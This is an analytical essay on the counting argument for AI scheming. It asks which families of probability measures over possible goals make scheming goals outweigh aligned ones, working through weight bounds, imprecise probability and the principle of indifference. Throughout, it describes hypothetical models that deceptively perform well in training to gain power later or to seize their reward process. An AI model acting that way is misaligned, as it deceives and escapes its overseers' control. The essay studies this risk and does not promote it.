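# Which restrictions on measures over AI goals make schemers outnumber aligned goals under every measure

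## The counting argument for scheming and why it needs a measure

Scheming is a hypothetical failure of AI training in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Much of the case for expecting it rests on the claim that, of all the goals that would make a model score well in training, more lead to scheming than to anything else. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) set out the version of this argument that Carlsmith's critics have since worked from.

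### Schemers and the training episode

Developers train a neural network by running it on tasks, scoring what it does and adjusting its numerical weights. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), makes many small adjustments, each in a direction that would have improved the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is called reward. Training shapes the model's behaviour but does not directly set its goal, so two models with quite different goals can behave alike in training and get the same reward.

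A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, meets three conditions. It understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards, which he calls situational awareness. It has a goal about what happens after the current training episode. And it believes that scoring well now will serve that goal by bringing more power later, for itself or for other AIs. The most common reason offered for this belief is that a low score leads SGD to alter the model, perhaps including its goal, while a high score leaves the goal more or less intact. In an example Carlsmith borrows from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a robot being trained to go to place A wants, over the long run, to go to place B. It goes to A until the threat of modification has passed, and then goes to B as often as it likes.

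Other writers use "scheming" more loosely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), for instance, applies it to covert misalignment in general, including deliberate underperformance and strategic deception, whatever the motive. A model that hides a shortcut to get immediate reward could count as scheming under that definition, though not under Carlsmith's. The counting argument needs Carlsmith's narrower definition because it relies on the idea that having power later is useful for nearly any long-term goal.

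"Later" here means after the episode, which Carlsmith defines as the period of time such that training does not actively push a model to consider anything beyond it. If a training run lasts from January to July 2023, no episode in it can exceed six months, because training cannot adjust the model in response to anything that happens after the run ends. The episode may also be much shorter, and it need not match what developers call an episode, such as one game of chess. Carlsmith's test case is an agent that can each day either take 1 unit of reward or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give, the episode is longer than a day. He reports that simple agents trained with one standard algorithm learned to take.

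### Four kinds of model that score well

Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would do well.

A *training saint* wants gold coins on the episode, which is the specified goal, meaning what the reward process rewards when nobody tampers with it. A *misgeneralised non-training-gamer* wants something that coincided with the specified goal in training. For example, if every gold object in training was a coin, the model may have come to want gold objects in general, and it would lose reward in a new setting where gold cupcakes were easier to get. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants reward, or a good result at some stage of the process that assigns it, for its own sake. A *schemer* might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, and it collects coins because getting reward now helps it gain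 power later. Reward seekers and schemers both play what Carlsmith, following Ajeya Cotra, calls the training game, which means they understand the reward process and deliberately aim at it.

None of these classes is the same as the class of aligned models. A goal is aligned if the designers intended the model to pursue it, so a training saint is aligned only if the designers rewarded what they meant to reward. If they wanted the model to collect coins without damaging the furniture but rewarded only collecting coins, the saint is misaligned. In principle, a misgeneralised goal could be the one they intended. Reward seekers may try to seize control of the process that scores them, even though they are not schemers.

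Let S be the set of goals that lead to scheming and A the set of aligned goals. A goal belongs to S only if scheming would look worthwhile to a model with that goal, which depends on more than the goal's content. Carlsmith doubts that it always would. Training might keep changing a model's goal however well the model scores, or power might be too unlikely or come too late to serve the goal. Less ambitious goals would then drop out of S. Comparing S with A therefore requires fixed assumptions about these prospects.

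### The argument, strict and hazy

Carlsmith's counting argument compares only models that would score well in training. It has four steps:

1. The non-schemers among them need fairly specific goals. In the example, they must want gold coins on the episode, something very closely correlated with gold coins, or reward on the episode.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good strategy for pursuing them.
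3. In this sense there are "more" schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

A bare count of possible goals would ignore the selection that training does. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories build working cars because engineers don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith's version of the argument allows for some of this selection by counting only models that earn high reward in training, and it holds that schemers are still the larger group among them. He thinks that some form of this reasoning underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers, including the argument that SGD favours simple goals and that schemers can have simpler ones.

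The *strict* counting argument infers directly from there being more possible schemers that a model is probably a schemer. Carlsmith does not see how to justify that inference. It could be a claim about SGD, that every high-scoring model is equally likely to emerge. That would require the models to earn equal reward and to do equally well on whatever else SGD favours, and schemers and other models differ in ways that could matter to both. The inference could instead express ignorance, giving each model the same probability because nobody knows which ones SGD favours. But if SGD may favour a whole class, it is unclear why ignorance should be spread over individual models. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may prefer Mexican food, so someone who does not know his tastes has some reason to divide the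 probability by cuisine instead of by restaurant.

The *hazy* counting argument is the version that moves Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong further account of why training would avoid it. The number of scheming goals still matters. A model could in principle game its training because it wanted its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith doesn't give that hypothesis comparable weight because so few goals would lead to it. He admits that the hazy version is "unprincipled and informal" and says he would like a better way to break it down.

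Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human-level model, trained by fairly standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He says the number comes from his gut. He finds scheming goals "scarily common in goal-space", but thinks the full story of a particular model scoring well to gain power later is specific and conjunctive. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability of scheming at 0.1 per cent or less. They argue that the hazy version of the counting argument fails along with the strict one, because it spreads belief over an ill-defined set of "ways" that a model could develop.

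### Why a count is not enough

In a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that the space of possible goals is not well defined, and that in the abstract it seems infinite in a way that needs a measure instead of a count. A measure assigns a non-negative weight to each set of goals, and the weights of sets with no members in common add up. If μ is a goal measure, "more schemers than aligned goals" means μ(S) > μ(A), and whether this holds can depend on μ.

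The clearest reason to replace counting with a measure is that there may be infinitely many goals. Suppose they all had the same positive probability ε. Any collection of more than 1/ε of them would then have a total probability above 1, which is impossible. Setting ε to zero does not help if the goals can be listed one after another, because the probability of the whole list is the sum of the individual probabilities, which would be 0 instead of 1.

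Counting goals directly doesn't show whether scheming goals outnumber aligned ones, because both sets are infinite. The scheming goals include "as many paperclips as possible up to the year n", for every year n from some distant date onwards. The aligned goals include "do what the designers intended and, between equally good ways of doing it, prefer the one that takes closest to n seconds", for every whole number n. These two lists can be matched one to one, ten scheming goals to each aligned goal, or ten aligned goals to each scheming goal, with none left over in any case. Goals that vary continuously can have a uniform measure, but only relative to a chosen scale, since a measure that is uniform in r is not uniform in r².

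Carlsmith's footnote also points to an apparent way out. A network's weights have finitely many possible settings on a real computer, so we can literally count them, but this counts settings rather than goals. Imagine a tiny network with eight settings. Five produce a model with the one aligned goal, and the other three produce models whose goals are, respectively, paperclips, staples and happiness over all time. Schemers lead 3 to 1 if we count goals but trail 3 to 5 if we count settings. If we treat the three scheming goals as variants of one, "some quantity over all time", the count of goals is tied at 1 to 1, and if we instead split the aligned goal into five variants, schemers are behind again. Finite counts give definite answers, but each corresponds to a particular measure, and the choice between them needs its own defence. The principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities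 equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them, has the same problem, because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

The restaurant comparison suggests dividing the weight by class. If each of Carlsmith's four classes gets a quarter of the weight, and the training saints are exactly the aligned models, then schemers and aligned models get equal weight, however many scheming goals there are.

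Even an agreed measure of how many goals there are would not settle what training produces, because training need not pick each goal with equal probability. Belrose and Pope give an example where assuming equal probability predicts very badly. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 different functions fit the examples perfectly. The share of these that also get even half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet trained networks do generalise to unseen sums. Networks can also learn solutions that fail to generalise. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to score near-perfectly on the training examples and at chance on new ones.

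That is strong evidence against a uniform measure over functions, but weaker evidence against counting arguments in general. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so a measure that counts weight settings instead of functions could predict generalisation.

Carlsmith's arithmetic shows how much selection by SGD could matter. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals, about 10³⁰, for every non-scheming one. If each step of SGD can halve the number of remaining goals, then a hundred steps' worth of selection against schemers makes the odds even, and a hundred and ten makes them about a thousand to one against scheming. A very large training run may have more than a million steps. But this selection requires something that distinguishes schemers from non-schemers, and high reward alone does not, since schemers earn it too. Carlsmith's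 main candidate is the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do.

One defender of counting arguments, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, granted that a measure is always necessary but claimed that "for all measures that seem reasonable" AI systems come out caring about something other than human values. This claim covers a whole family of measures, but the word "reasonable" leaves the family vague. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a forum post critical of such arguments, made a weaker claim that almost none of the ways to spread one's uncertainty would give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The poster replied that this was "just a counting argument about counting arguments". The reply is fair, because "almost none" presupposes a measure over measures. A claim about every measure in a stated family avoids this objection, but the difficulty is then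 how to choose the family.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Let N be the set of all non-scheming goals that would score well in training, namely those of the saints, the misgeneralised models and the reward seekers. People discussing counting tend to conflate three statements.

- Schemers outweigh aligned goals: μ(S) > μ(A).
- Schemers outweigh all high-scoring non-schemers: μ(S) > μ(N).
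- Training will probably yield a schemer: the probability of that outcome is above one half.

Carlsmith's third step compares schemers with N, and his conclusion is about what training yields. The subject here is the weaker comparison with A. If A includes only aligned goals that would score well in training, it lies inside N, so schemers outweigh A under any measure on which they outweigh N. But they can outweigh A without outweighing N. If schemers have 30 per cent of the weight, aligned goals 10 per cent and other non-schemers 60 per cent, schemers outweigh aligned goals three to one but are still a minority. Someone who shares Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent can consistently hold that schemers are likelier than aligned models, as long as aligned models get less than that.

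A proof that μ(S) > μ(A) would not show how much weight μ gives to goals that are neither scheming nor aligned. We could not infer from it the probable result of training unless μ matched the probability that training produces each goal. Disproving the inequality for a given measure would also show that schemers do not outweigh non-schemers as a whole under that measure, since non-schemers include all aligned goals.

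## What it means for schemers to outnumber aligned goals under every measure

The admissible family M is the set of measures under consideration. Schemers *robustly dominate* aligned goals when μ(S) > μ(A) for every μ in M. In that case, people who agree on the possible goals but disagree about their weights can still agree that schemers outweigh aligned goals, if their measures are all in M. A single measure in M on which aligned goals weigh at least as much as schemers refutes the claim, so robust dominance gets harder to establish as M grows.

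*Counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox against counting arguments, but the paradox is also a simple case of agreement across a family of measures. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. The paper concludes that the problem has no correct answer until we know how the chord was chosen. That is right about the exact probability, but under all three methods a long chord is no more likely than a short one. Someone who is sure that one of the three was used can conclude this without knowing which. They can't conclude it if they also allow for a fourth method, such as always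 drawing a diameter, because a diameter is always longer than the triangle's side.

### Sets of probability functions

The theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley developed at length in a 1991 book, covers this kind of reasoning. A set of probability functions represents a person's state of evidence, and she asserts only what holds under every function in the set. Bas van Fraassen called such a set a representor, and Isaac Levi called it a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee, with each function as the opinion of one member.

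The *lower probability* of a statement is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the highest. (With infinitely many functions, these may be limits that the values approach but never reach.) For the long chord, the lower probability is 1/4 and the upper is 1/2. Ordinary probability is the special case where the two are always equal.

De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* defines the corresponding bounds in Walley's models through bets. The lower value of a gamble is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper value is the lowest price she would sell it for. At prices between the two, she may do neither. In these terms, someone who accepts robust dominance would bet at even odds that a model is a schemer rather than aligned, with the bet called off if it is neither.

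The betting definition helps with a dispute in the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*. The author had argued that deep ignorance about AI goals does not justify 50-50 odds, and that the right attitude might be Knightian uncertainty, which we cannot express as a number. A commenter replied with a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Refusing seemed absurd to the commenter, and accepting seemed to imply a probability. But the bet is favourable at any probability of survival above about one in a hundred billion, so accepting it implies only that the lower probability of survival is above that threshold. It does not require a single probability. The author gave a similar answer, saying they would be reluctant to bet near 50-50 and more willing further away from it.

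Roger White raised a well-known objection to imprecise probabilities in 2010. Suppose a woman has no idea whether some statement p is true, and her set of functions gives it every value between 0 and 1. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and paints whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "p" showing, so it landed heads exactly if p is true. If a function gave p the probability x before the toss, it gave seeing "p" a probability of x/2 (heads, with p true) plus (1 − x)/2 (tails, with p false), or 1/2 in total. The heads case contributes x/2 of that 1/2, so the function now gives heads the probability x. Across the whole set, her probability for heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to the full range between 0 and 1. White found it absurd that seeing how a fair coin landed could have this effect.

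James Joyce, who defended imprecise probabilities in the same year, accepted this result. Seeing "p" come up is evidence about whether the coin landed heads, but its strength and direction depend on how likely p was, and she has no idea how likely that was. The arithmetic supports him insofar as she has updated every function in the set correctly on what she saw, but it does not show that she should have started with such a wide set.

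Robust dominance is useful whether or not a rational person must have a single probability for everything. Someone who thinks so can treat M as a list of candidates for that probability. Robust dominance then means that schemers outweigh aligned goals whichever candidate is chosen.

### "All measures that seem reasonable"

The claim that AI systems end up with goals other than human values "for all measures that seem reasonable" has the same form as robust dominance. It comes from an exchange between two commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, probably in late 2025. One of them doubted that counting matters once we weight goals by their simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

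The other commenter answered that counting still works if we multiply each count by the relative probability of the goals counted. They suggested weighting goals by complexity or, better, by a coherent model of what deep learning favours. When the first commenter brought up an experiment in which a small change to the training data corrected a network's goal, the other maintained that the conclusion held on "any reasonable attempt" they could make at describing the bias of neural networks. But they did not write down any of these measures or derive the conclusion from one, so it is hard to tell which measures the claim covers.

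A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* came closer to stating a restriction, arguing that friendly goals take up a tiny fraction of almost any space of possible AIs "unless we put in a bunch of very specific information". This restriction would exclude measures that build in a lot of information about which goals are friendly, and a limit on that information can be made exact.

Both claims, however, are about misaligned goals in general, which include the goals of reward seekers and most misgeneralised models as well as those of schemers. Misaligned goals could outweigh aligned ones on every reasonable measure even if schemers' goals did so on only some.

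Another commenter in the GPT-5 thread argued that the best way to satisfy any goal is to scheme and give the right answers during training. If so, nearly every misaligned goal would belong to S, which would close most of this gap. The same commenter thought such scheming was far beyond the small game-playing networks in the experiments under discussion, and was not sure it was a good way to think about current language models either. The argument may also fail for short-term goals, since power next year does little to achieve a goal about the next five minutes.

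### With no restriction, dominance fails

Two elementary results show how much depends on the choice of family of measures. We derive both here from the definitions, not from the literature on scheming. Both assume that S and A have no goals in common. This assumption doesn't affect the comparison, because a goal in both sets would add the same weight to each side.

**Result 1.** *If M contains every measure and there is at least one aligned goal, schemers do not robustly dominate aligned goals.*

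To prove it, choose an aligned goal a and consider the measure μ that puts all its weight on a. Then μ(A) = 1 and μ(S) = 0, so the inequality fails. The argument works whether there are finitely or infinitely many goals.

A defender of the counting argument could not comfortably reply that no aligned goal is possible. The case for AI risk usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The blog essay *counting arguments and ai* criticises how others use the thesis but accepts this basic version as roughly correct. If nearly any goal is possible for a capable AI, then presumably some aligned ones are.

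Requiring every possible goal to get some weight does not help much, because a measure could still put 99 per cent of its weight on an aligned goal a and spread the remaining 1 per cent over everything else. Aligned goals do not robustly dominate schemers either, since another measure puts all its weight on paperclips. When every measure is admissible, the lower probability of scheming is 0 and the upper probability is 1, and evidence may not narrow this range. Schemers robustly dominate only if a restriction excludes every measure that concentrates on aligned goals.

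### Limiting how unequal the weights can be

A simple way to exclude them is to limit how much more weight one goal can have than another. Suppose there are finitely many goals, and let B be a number of at least 1. The family M now contains every measure on which each goal has positive weight and no goal has more than B times the weight of any other. If B is 1, all goals have equal weight, which Carlsmith finds to be the assumption behind the strict counting argument. Larger values of B allow for more ignorance about what training favours.

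**Result 2.** *Under weight bound B, schemers robustly dominate aligned goals exactly when |S| > B·|A|,* where |S| is the number of schemers and |A| is the number of aligned goals.

For the proof, let m be the smallest weight that a given measure in the family assigns to any goal. The scheming goals together weigh at least m·|S|. No goal weighs more than B·m, so the aligned goals together weigh at most B·m·|A|. If |S| > B·|A|, the schemers therefore outweigh the aligned goals under every measure in the family. Now suppose |S| ≤ B·|A|. The family includes the measure that gives every aligned goal weight B and every other goal weight 1. Under that measure, the aligned goals weigh B·|A|, at least as much as the schemers' |S|, so dominance fails.

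In an example with 20 goals, 12 are scheming, 3 are aligned and 5 are neither. Since 12/3 = 4, schemers robustly dominate for any B below 4. The ranges below are probabilities, found by dividing each measure by its total weight.

| Weight bound B | Probability of a scheming goal | Probability of an aligned goal | Schemers outweigh aligned goals on every measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 15% | Yes |
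| 2 | 43% to 75% | 8% to 26% | Yes |
| 3 | 33% to 82% | 6% to 35% | Yes |
| 4 | 27% to 86% | 4% to 41% | No (a tie is possible) |
| 5 | 23% to 88% | 3% to 47% | No |

When B is 3, the two ranges overlap even though schemers robustly dominate. The lower probability of scheming is 33 per cent and the upper probability of alignment is 35 per cent, but no single measure gives both values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such ranges do not adequately represent a person's belief, and one thing they leave out is whether two values come from the same measure. To test for robust dominance, we have to compare S with A on each measure.

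How small B must be also depends on the claim. Of the 20 goals, 17 are misaligned, so misaligned goals outweigh aligned ones on every measure as long as B is below 17/3, or about 5.7. If B is 5, the forum claim is therefore true of misaligned goals in this example but false of schemers. For schemers to be the majority on every measure, B must be below 1.5, because the 12 scheming goals have to outweigh the other 8 together.

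### A hundred bits

The same calculation applies to Carlsmith's toy ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals to every non-scheming one, which he says he made up. Every aligned goal in his comparison is non-scheming, so there are at least 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for each aligned one, and schemers robustly dominate for every B below 2¹⁰⁰. If only one in a thousand non-scheming goals were aligned, schemers would robustly dominate for every B below about 2¹¹⁰.

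That allows for a lot of ignorance about how to weight the goals. Suppose only one goal is non-scheming, and it is aligned. If it can weigh up to B times as much as any scheming goal, the lower probability of scheming is 99.9 per cent when B is 2⁹⁰, two thirds when B is 2⁹⁹, and one half when B is 2¹⁰⁰.

These ratios are easier to handle in bits, where each bit is a factor of 2. In Carlsmith's arithmetic, a hundred bits of selection against schemers cancel their advantage, and unequal starting weights can also reduce it. If one goal can start with up to 2ᵇ times the weight of another, and training then favours aligned goals over scheming ones by up to k bits, robust dominance holds only if b + k is less than 100. For example, if starting weights can differ by 30 bits, 70 bits of selection are enough to end robust dominance.

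A hundred bits may not be a lot. It is about three times the 33 bits needed to single out one person from a world population of eight billion, and Carlsmith compares this to Mark Xu's observation that strong evidence is common in ordinary reasoning. A hundred bits also looks modest next to the length of a training run. Carlsmith gives a figure of more than a million updates for a model with over a trillion parameters, though he got it from an informal conversation with a friend and did not check it. Over a million updates, a hundred bits is 0.0001 bits per update, so each update would have to favour non-schemers by only 0.007 per cent on average, provided that the effects multiply. If schemers and non-schemers differed only during the last 10,000 updates, because the model did not understand its situation before then, the figure would be 0.7 per cent.

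Much larger ratios would be within reach on the same assumptions. One commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, which is about 33,000 bits, or 0.033 bits per update over a million updates. The commenter offered this as just the first number that came to mind, not as a forecast, and thought that almost all the work lay in figuring out how the details of training change it. The post's author replied that a vanishingly small fraction of the possible sets of DNA for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution produced them anyway because they were useful under the selection that actually took place.

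By these figures, a long training run could supply a hundred bits of selection against schemers, but it might not. If the updates rule out equal shares of the scheming and aligned goals, the ratio stays at 2¹⁰⁰. Selection could also favour schemers, and if each update did so by 0.007 per cent, the ratio would grow to 2²⁰⁰. SGD is also only loosely analogous to a filter on a pool of goals, because it adjusts one model at a time. Once that model is a schemer that scores as well as it can, even a large number of further updates may put little pressure on its goal.

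Still, Carlsmith thinks it plausible that SGD would select against schemers even at a substantial disadvantage in other respects. If so, a B far below 2¹⁰⁰ would exclude a possibility he takes seriously.

### What could justify a weight bound

The bound makes sense only for a finite list of goals, for the same reason that infinitely many goals cannot all have the same positive probability. Someone therefore has to decide which goals to list and how finely to distinguish them, and B depends on that decision.

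In the 20-goal example with B set at 3, schemers robustly dominate, since 12 is more than 3 × 3. If we split each scheming goal into two variants, such as one preferring red staples and one preferring blue, there are 24 scheming goals, and Result 2 seems to allow any B below 8, though nothing about the AI has changed. But if an aligned goal could weigh three times as much as a scheming goal before the split, and the two variants share the old goal's weight equally, then an aligned goal can weigh six times as much as each variant. The bound for the longer list should therefore be 6, which makes the comparison 24 to 18, the same ratio as 12 to 9. Splitting goals more finely strengthens the case for dominance only if B stays the same, and a defender would need some reason to keep it the same.

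The addition network that Belrose and Pope discuss suggests that we can't defend a small B by claiming that SGD has no strong preferences among the models that fit its training data. According to a footnote in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, it takes about 179 megabytes, or 1.4 billion bits, to specify one of the functions that fit the network's training examples. A short calculation shows that only about one in 2 to the power of 600 million of these functions gets at least half of the unseen sums right. If trained networks usually do at least that well, then by the reasoning behind Result 2, the process that produces them must favour some functions over others by a factor of at least 2 to the power of 600 million, which is vastly larger than 2¹⁰⁰.

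The example rules out treating a B of ten or a thousand as the cautious default for whatever list of goals we have drawn up. But goals are not functions from sums to answers, and a strong preference for functions that generalise need not be a preference for aligned goals. The number of scheming goals might also be far larger than 2¹⁰⁰ if we distinguished goals as finely as these functions.

The commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* suggested limiting the information in the measure, which would provide a different kind of justification. On this view, a measure that gives an aligned goal 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of any scheming goal contains a hundred bits of information in the aligned goal's favour, and a measure meant to express ignorance should not contain them. That requirement is reasonable for a measure of what we should expect before considering training, but poor for a measure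 of what training produces, because developers choose data and rewards to put in information about what they want. Justifying a limit on B would require knowing how much of that information affects the model's goal and whether it separates aligned goals from scheming ones, and both questions are open.

Any exact value of B will also look arbitrary, since a thousand seems no better justified than a thousand and one. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, argues that our degrees of belief are often vague, and models this vagueness by combining precise and imprecise probabilities. A family of measures could have a vague boundary in the same way. The vagueness matters little when the margin is wide. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for each aligned one, a defender needs only a good reason to think that B is far below 2¹⁰⁰, and does not have to choose between a B of a thousand (about 2¹⁰) and a B of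 a million (about 2²⁰).

The most direct evidence would come from training many models in similar ways and recording how often each goal appeared. If no goal appeared more than fifty times as often as another, that would give some support to a B of around fifty for that kind of training. But this would require a reliable way to tell which goal a model has, even when it is hiding its goal to do well in training. Anyone with such records could also compare the number of schemers with the number of aligned models directly, without counting possible goals.

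## How to tell a motivated restriction from one that assumes the conclusion

Let D be the family of all measures μ on which schemers outweigh aligned goals, that is, μ(S) > μ(A). Schemers robustly dominate aligned goals on a family M exactly when every measure in M belongs to D. D is therefore the largest such family, since every measure outside it gives aligned goals at least as much weight as schemers.

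We can easily find a restriction that makes schemers outnumber aligned goals under every measure. If at least one scheming goal is possible, we can restrict M to a single measure that puts all its weight on that goal. Someone with the opposite view can do the same with an aligned goal, so the fact that a restriction produces robust dominance is no evidence for the restriction.

A restriction assumes the conclusion, in the objectionable sense, when nobody would have a reason to accept it unless they already believed that schemers outweigh aligned goals. The fact that a restriction excludes every measure on which schemers don't outweigh aligned goals is no evidence against it, because the premises of any valid argument rule out every case in which the conclusion is false.

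### Four tests

The plainest way to assume the conclusion is to write it into the restriction, as the definition of D does. By contrast, we could check whether a measure satisfies the weight bound B from a list of goals and their weights, without knowing which goals are scheming and which are aligned.

A restriction can meet that requirement and still assume the conclusion in different words. "Goals about quantities summed over all time have at least half the total weight" mentions neither S nor A, but if scheming usually pays off for such goals, it is close to the claim that schemers have half the weight. So the restriction also needs a justification that someone who doubts the conclusion could accept.

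Even a neutral and plausible restriction may depend on how we happened to list the goals. "No goal weighs more than any other" sounds modest, but splitting one goal into two variants changes which measures it allows. And a reason that sounds good for goals may be one that we know to fail elsewhere. These four ways of going wrong give four tests:

1. *Neutral wording.* We can state the restriction without mentioning S or A.
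2. *Independent support.* There is a reason to accept it apart from the result it gives.
3. *Redescription.* It gives the same result when we describe the same goals differently.
4. *No false results.* The same reasoning does not prove something we know to be false.

Reliable records of trained models could justify a restriction that fails the test of neutral wording by naming the sets of scheming and aligned goals. But if we had such records, we would no longer need the restriction.

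An example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows how a restriction can fail the fourth test. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and the 100 observed so far are all black. If every way of colouring the other 900 is equally probable, the chance that they are all black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. We would be almost certain that some ravens are white, and the next raven would still have an even chance of being black. Schwarz concludes that a simple-minded rule of equal probabilities is incompatible with learning from experience.

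The rule also fails the test of redescription. If we instead start by treating every possible *number* of black ravens, from 0 to 1,000, as equally probable, then after the same observations the chance that all 1,000 are black is 101/1,001, or about 10 per cent.

### Cubes, restaurants and goals

In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson retells van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. We want the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot. Spreading probability evenly over the possible side lengths gives 1/2. But such a cube has a face area of at most a quarter of a square foot, so spreading probability evenly over the possible face areas gives 1/4. Doing the same with volume gives 1/8.

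| Quantity spread evenly | Full range | Range for a side of at most half a foot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0 to 1 foot | 0 to 1/2 | 50% |
| Face area | 0 to 1 square foot | 0 to 1/4 | 25% |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | 0 to 1/8 | 12.5% |

On all three measures, small cubes are no more likely than large ones, but this result depends on which measures we include. If we add one that is uniform in the square root of the side, small cubes are 71 per cent likely on that measure. The square root of the side seems an unnatural quantity, but side length is itself the square root of face area, so we need some account of which quantities are natural to justify excluding the new measure.

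The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a model's concern for an outcome halves with every h days of delay, where h is between 1 and 100. Suppose also that goals with h above 10 make scheming worthwhile and the rest are aligned. If h is uniformly distributed, schemers have 91 per cent of the weight. But we could equally describe these goals by the number of halvings per day, 1/h, which runs from 0.01 to 1. If 1/h is uniform, schemers have 9 per cent, and if the logarithm of h is uniform, they have half. The restriction "Spread the weight evenly over how far ahead the goals look" therefore fails the test of redescription, although it mentions neither S nor A.

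With finitely many possibilities, the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are grouped, as in Carlsmith's restaurant example. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in his town, which has 20 Chinese restaurants, 8 Thai and 2 Mexican. If each restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Mexican food is 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent. If each cuisine is equally likely, it is about 33 per cent. Carlsmith leans towards dividing by cuisine, but he thinks the number of restaurants has some relevance. For example, a cuisine with more restaurants has more variation in quality, so its best restaurant may be better.

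This suggests mixing the two measures, assigning a share λ of the weight by restaurant and the rest by cuisine. Chinese food then beats Mexican food for every λ above zero. Applied to goals, this mixture is perhaps the closest formal version of Carlsmith's hazy counting argument. If each of his four classes gets a quarter of the class-based share, counting individual goals gives nearly all the weight to schemers, and the training saints are the aligned models, then schemers outweigh aligned models for every λ above zero. This is a strong result, and requiring only that λ be above zero looks like a weak assumption.

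But it depends on there being four classes. Reward seekers and schemers both play the training game, so we could reasonably treat them as two branches of one class. Each of the three classes then gets a third of the class-based share. Schemers split their third equally with reward seekers, so they get a sixth, while saints get a third. Schemers then have a larger total share than saints only if λ is above 1/7. Both versions also leave out the possibility that SGD favours one class.

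### The case against indifference

Belrose and Pope think such puzzles show that the principle of indifference is invalid. They deny that coins and dice support it, since people build dice to land evenly and would not use unfair coins to make random decisions. If we describe a die by its exact orientation when it comes to rest, and treat all orientations as equally probable, we should expect to see dice balanced on their corners. If we describe any event only as happening or not happening, and treat the two as equally probable, everything has a 50 per cent chance. Assuming equal probabilities also gives bad predictions for the addition network.

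Their arguments count most directly against a single uniform measure. A family with a weight bound above 1 does not assume that all goals have equal weight, so someone could reject indifference and still accept the family. But the family still has the problem of redescription, because a bound of 3 on one list of goals is a bound of 6 on another.

A defender might reply that everyone has to start from some assumption about weights, and that an assumption stated openly can be reasonable. Michael Huemer defends part of this reply in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence, so if neither of those has a value before we look at the evidence, the result has no value either. A large sample doesn't always make the starting assumption irrelevant.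 Someone who treats every sequence of outcomes as equally probable will never agree with someone who treats every proportion as equally probable, however much data they share. Belrose and Pope's own very low estimate for scheming also depends on a judgement about what is likely before direct evidence is available.

A restriction is not discredited just because it is an assumption. If someone says "I give each class equal weight because I don't know which one training favours", others can see exactly what the conclusion rests on. But the conclusion is conditional on that weighting, so the defender still needs independent support to persuade someone who weights the classes differently.

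Huemer's general argument for indifference might motivate such a restriction. If probability measures how much reason we have to believe something, and we have no more reason to believe one possibility than another, then we have equal reason to believe both, so they are equally probable. He acknowledges that this treats reasons as a quantity, a premise that anyone who represents ignorance by a set of probability functions can reject. If the functions in the set give p every value from 0 to 1, nothing favours p over its denial, but it does not follow that p has a probability of one half.

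### Huemer's restriction

Huemer proposes applying indifference only at the most explanatorily basic level, so that the possibilities at that level get equal probabilities. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier states than later ones, parts than wholes, and underlying facts than the facts that hold in virtue of them.

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Red has a probability of 1/2 if we treat the lamp's two states as equally likely, and 1/3 if we treat the three colors as equally likely. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the marble's color explains the lamp's state. In another example, Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, and we want the probability that she took less than an hour and a half. It is 1/2 if we assume a uniform distribution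 over her journey time, and 2/3 if we assume one over her speed. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed caused the length of the journey.

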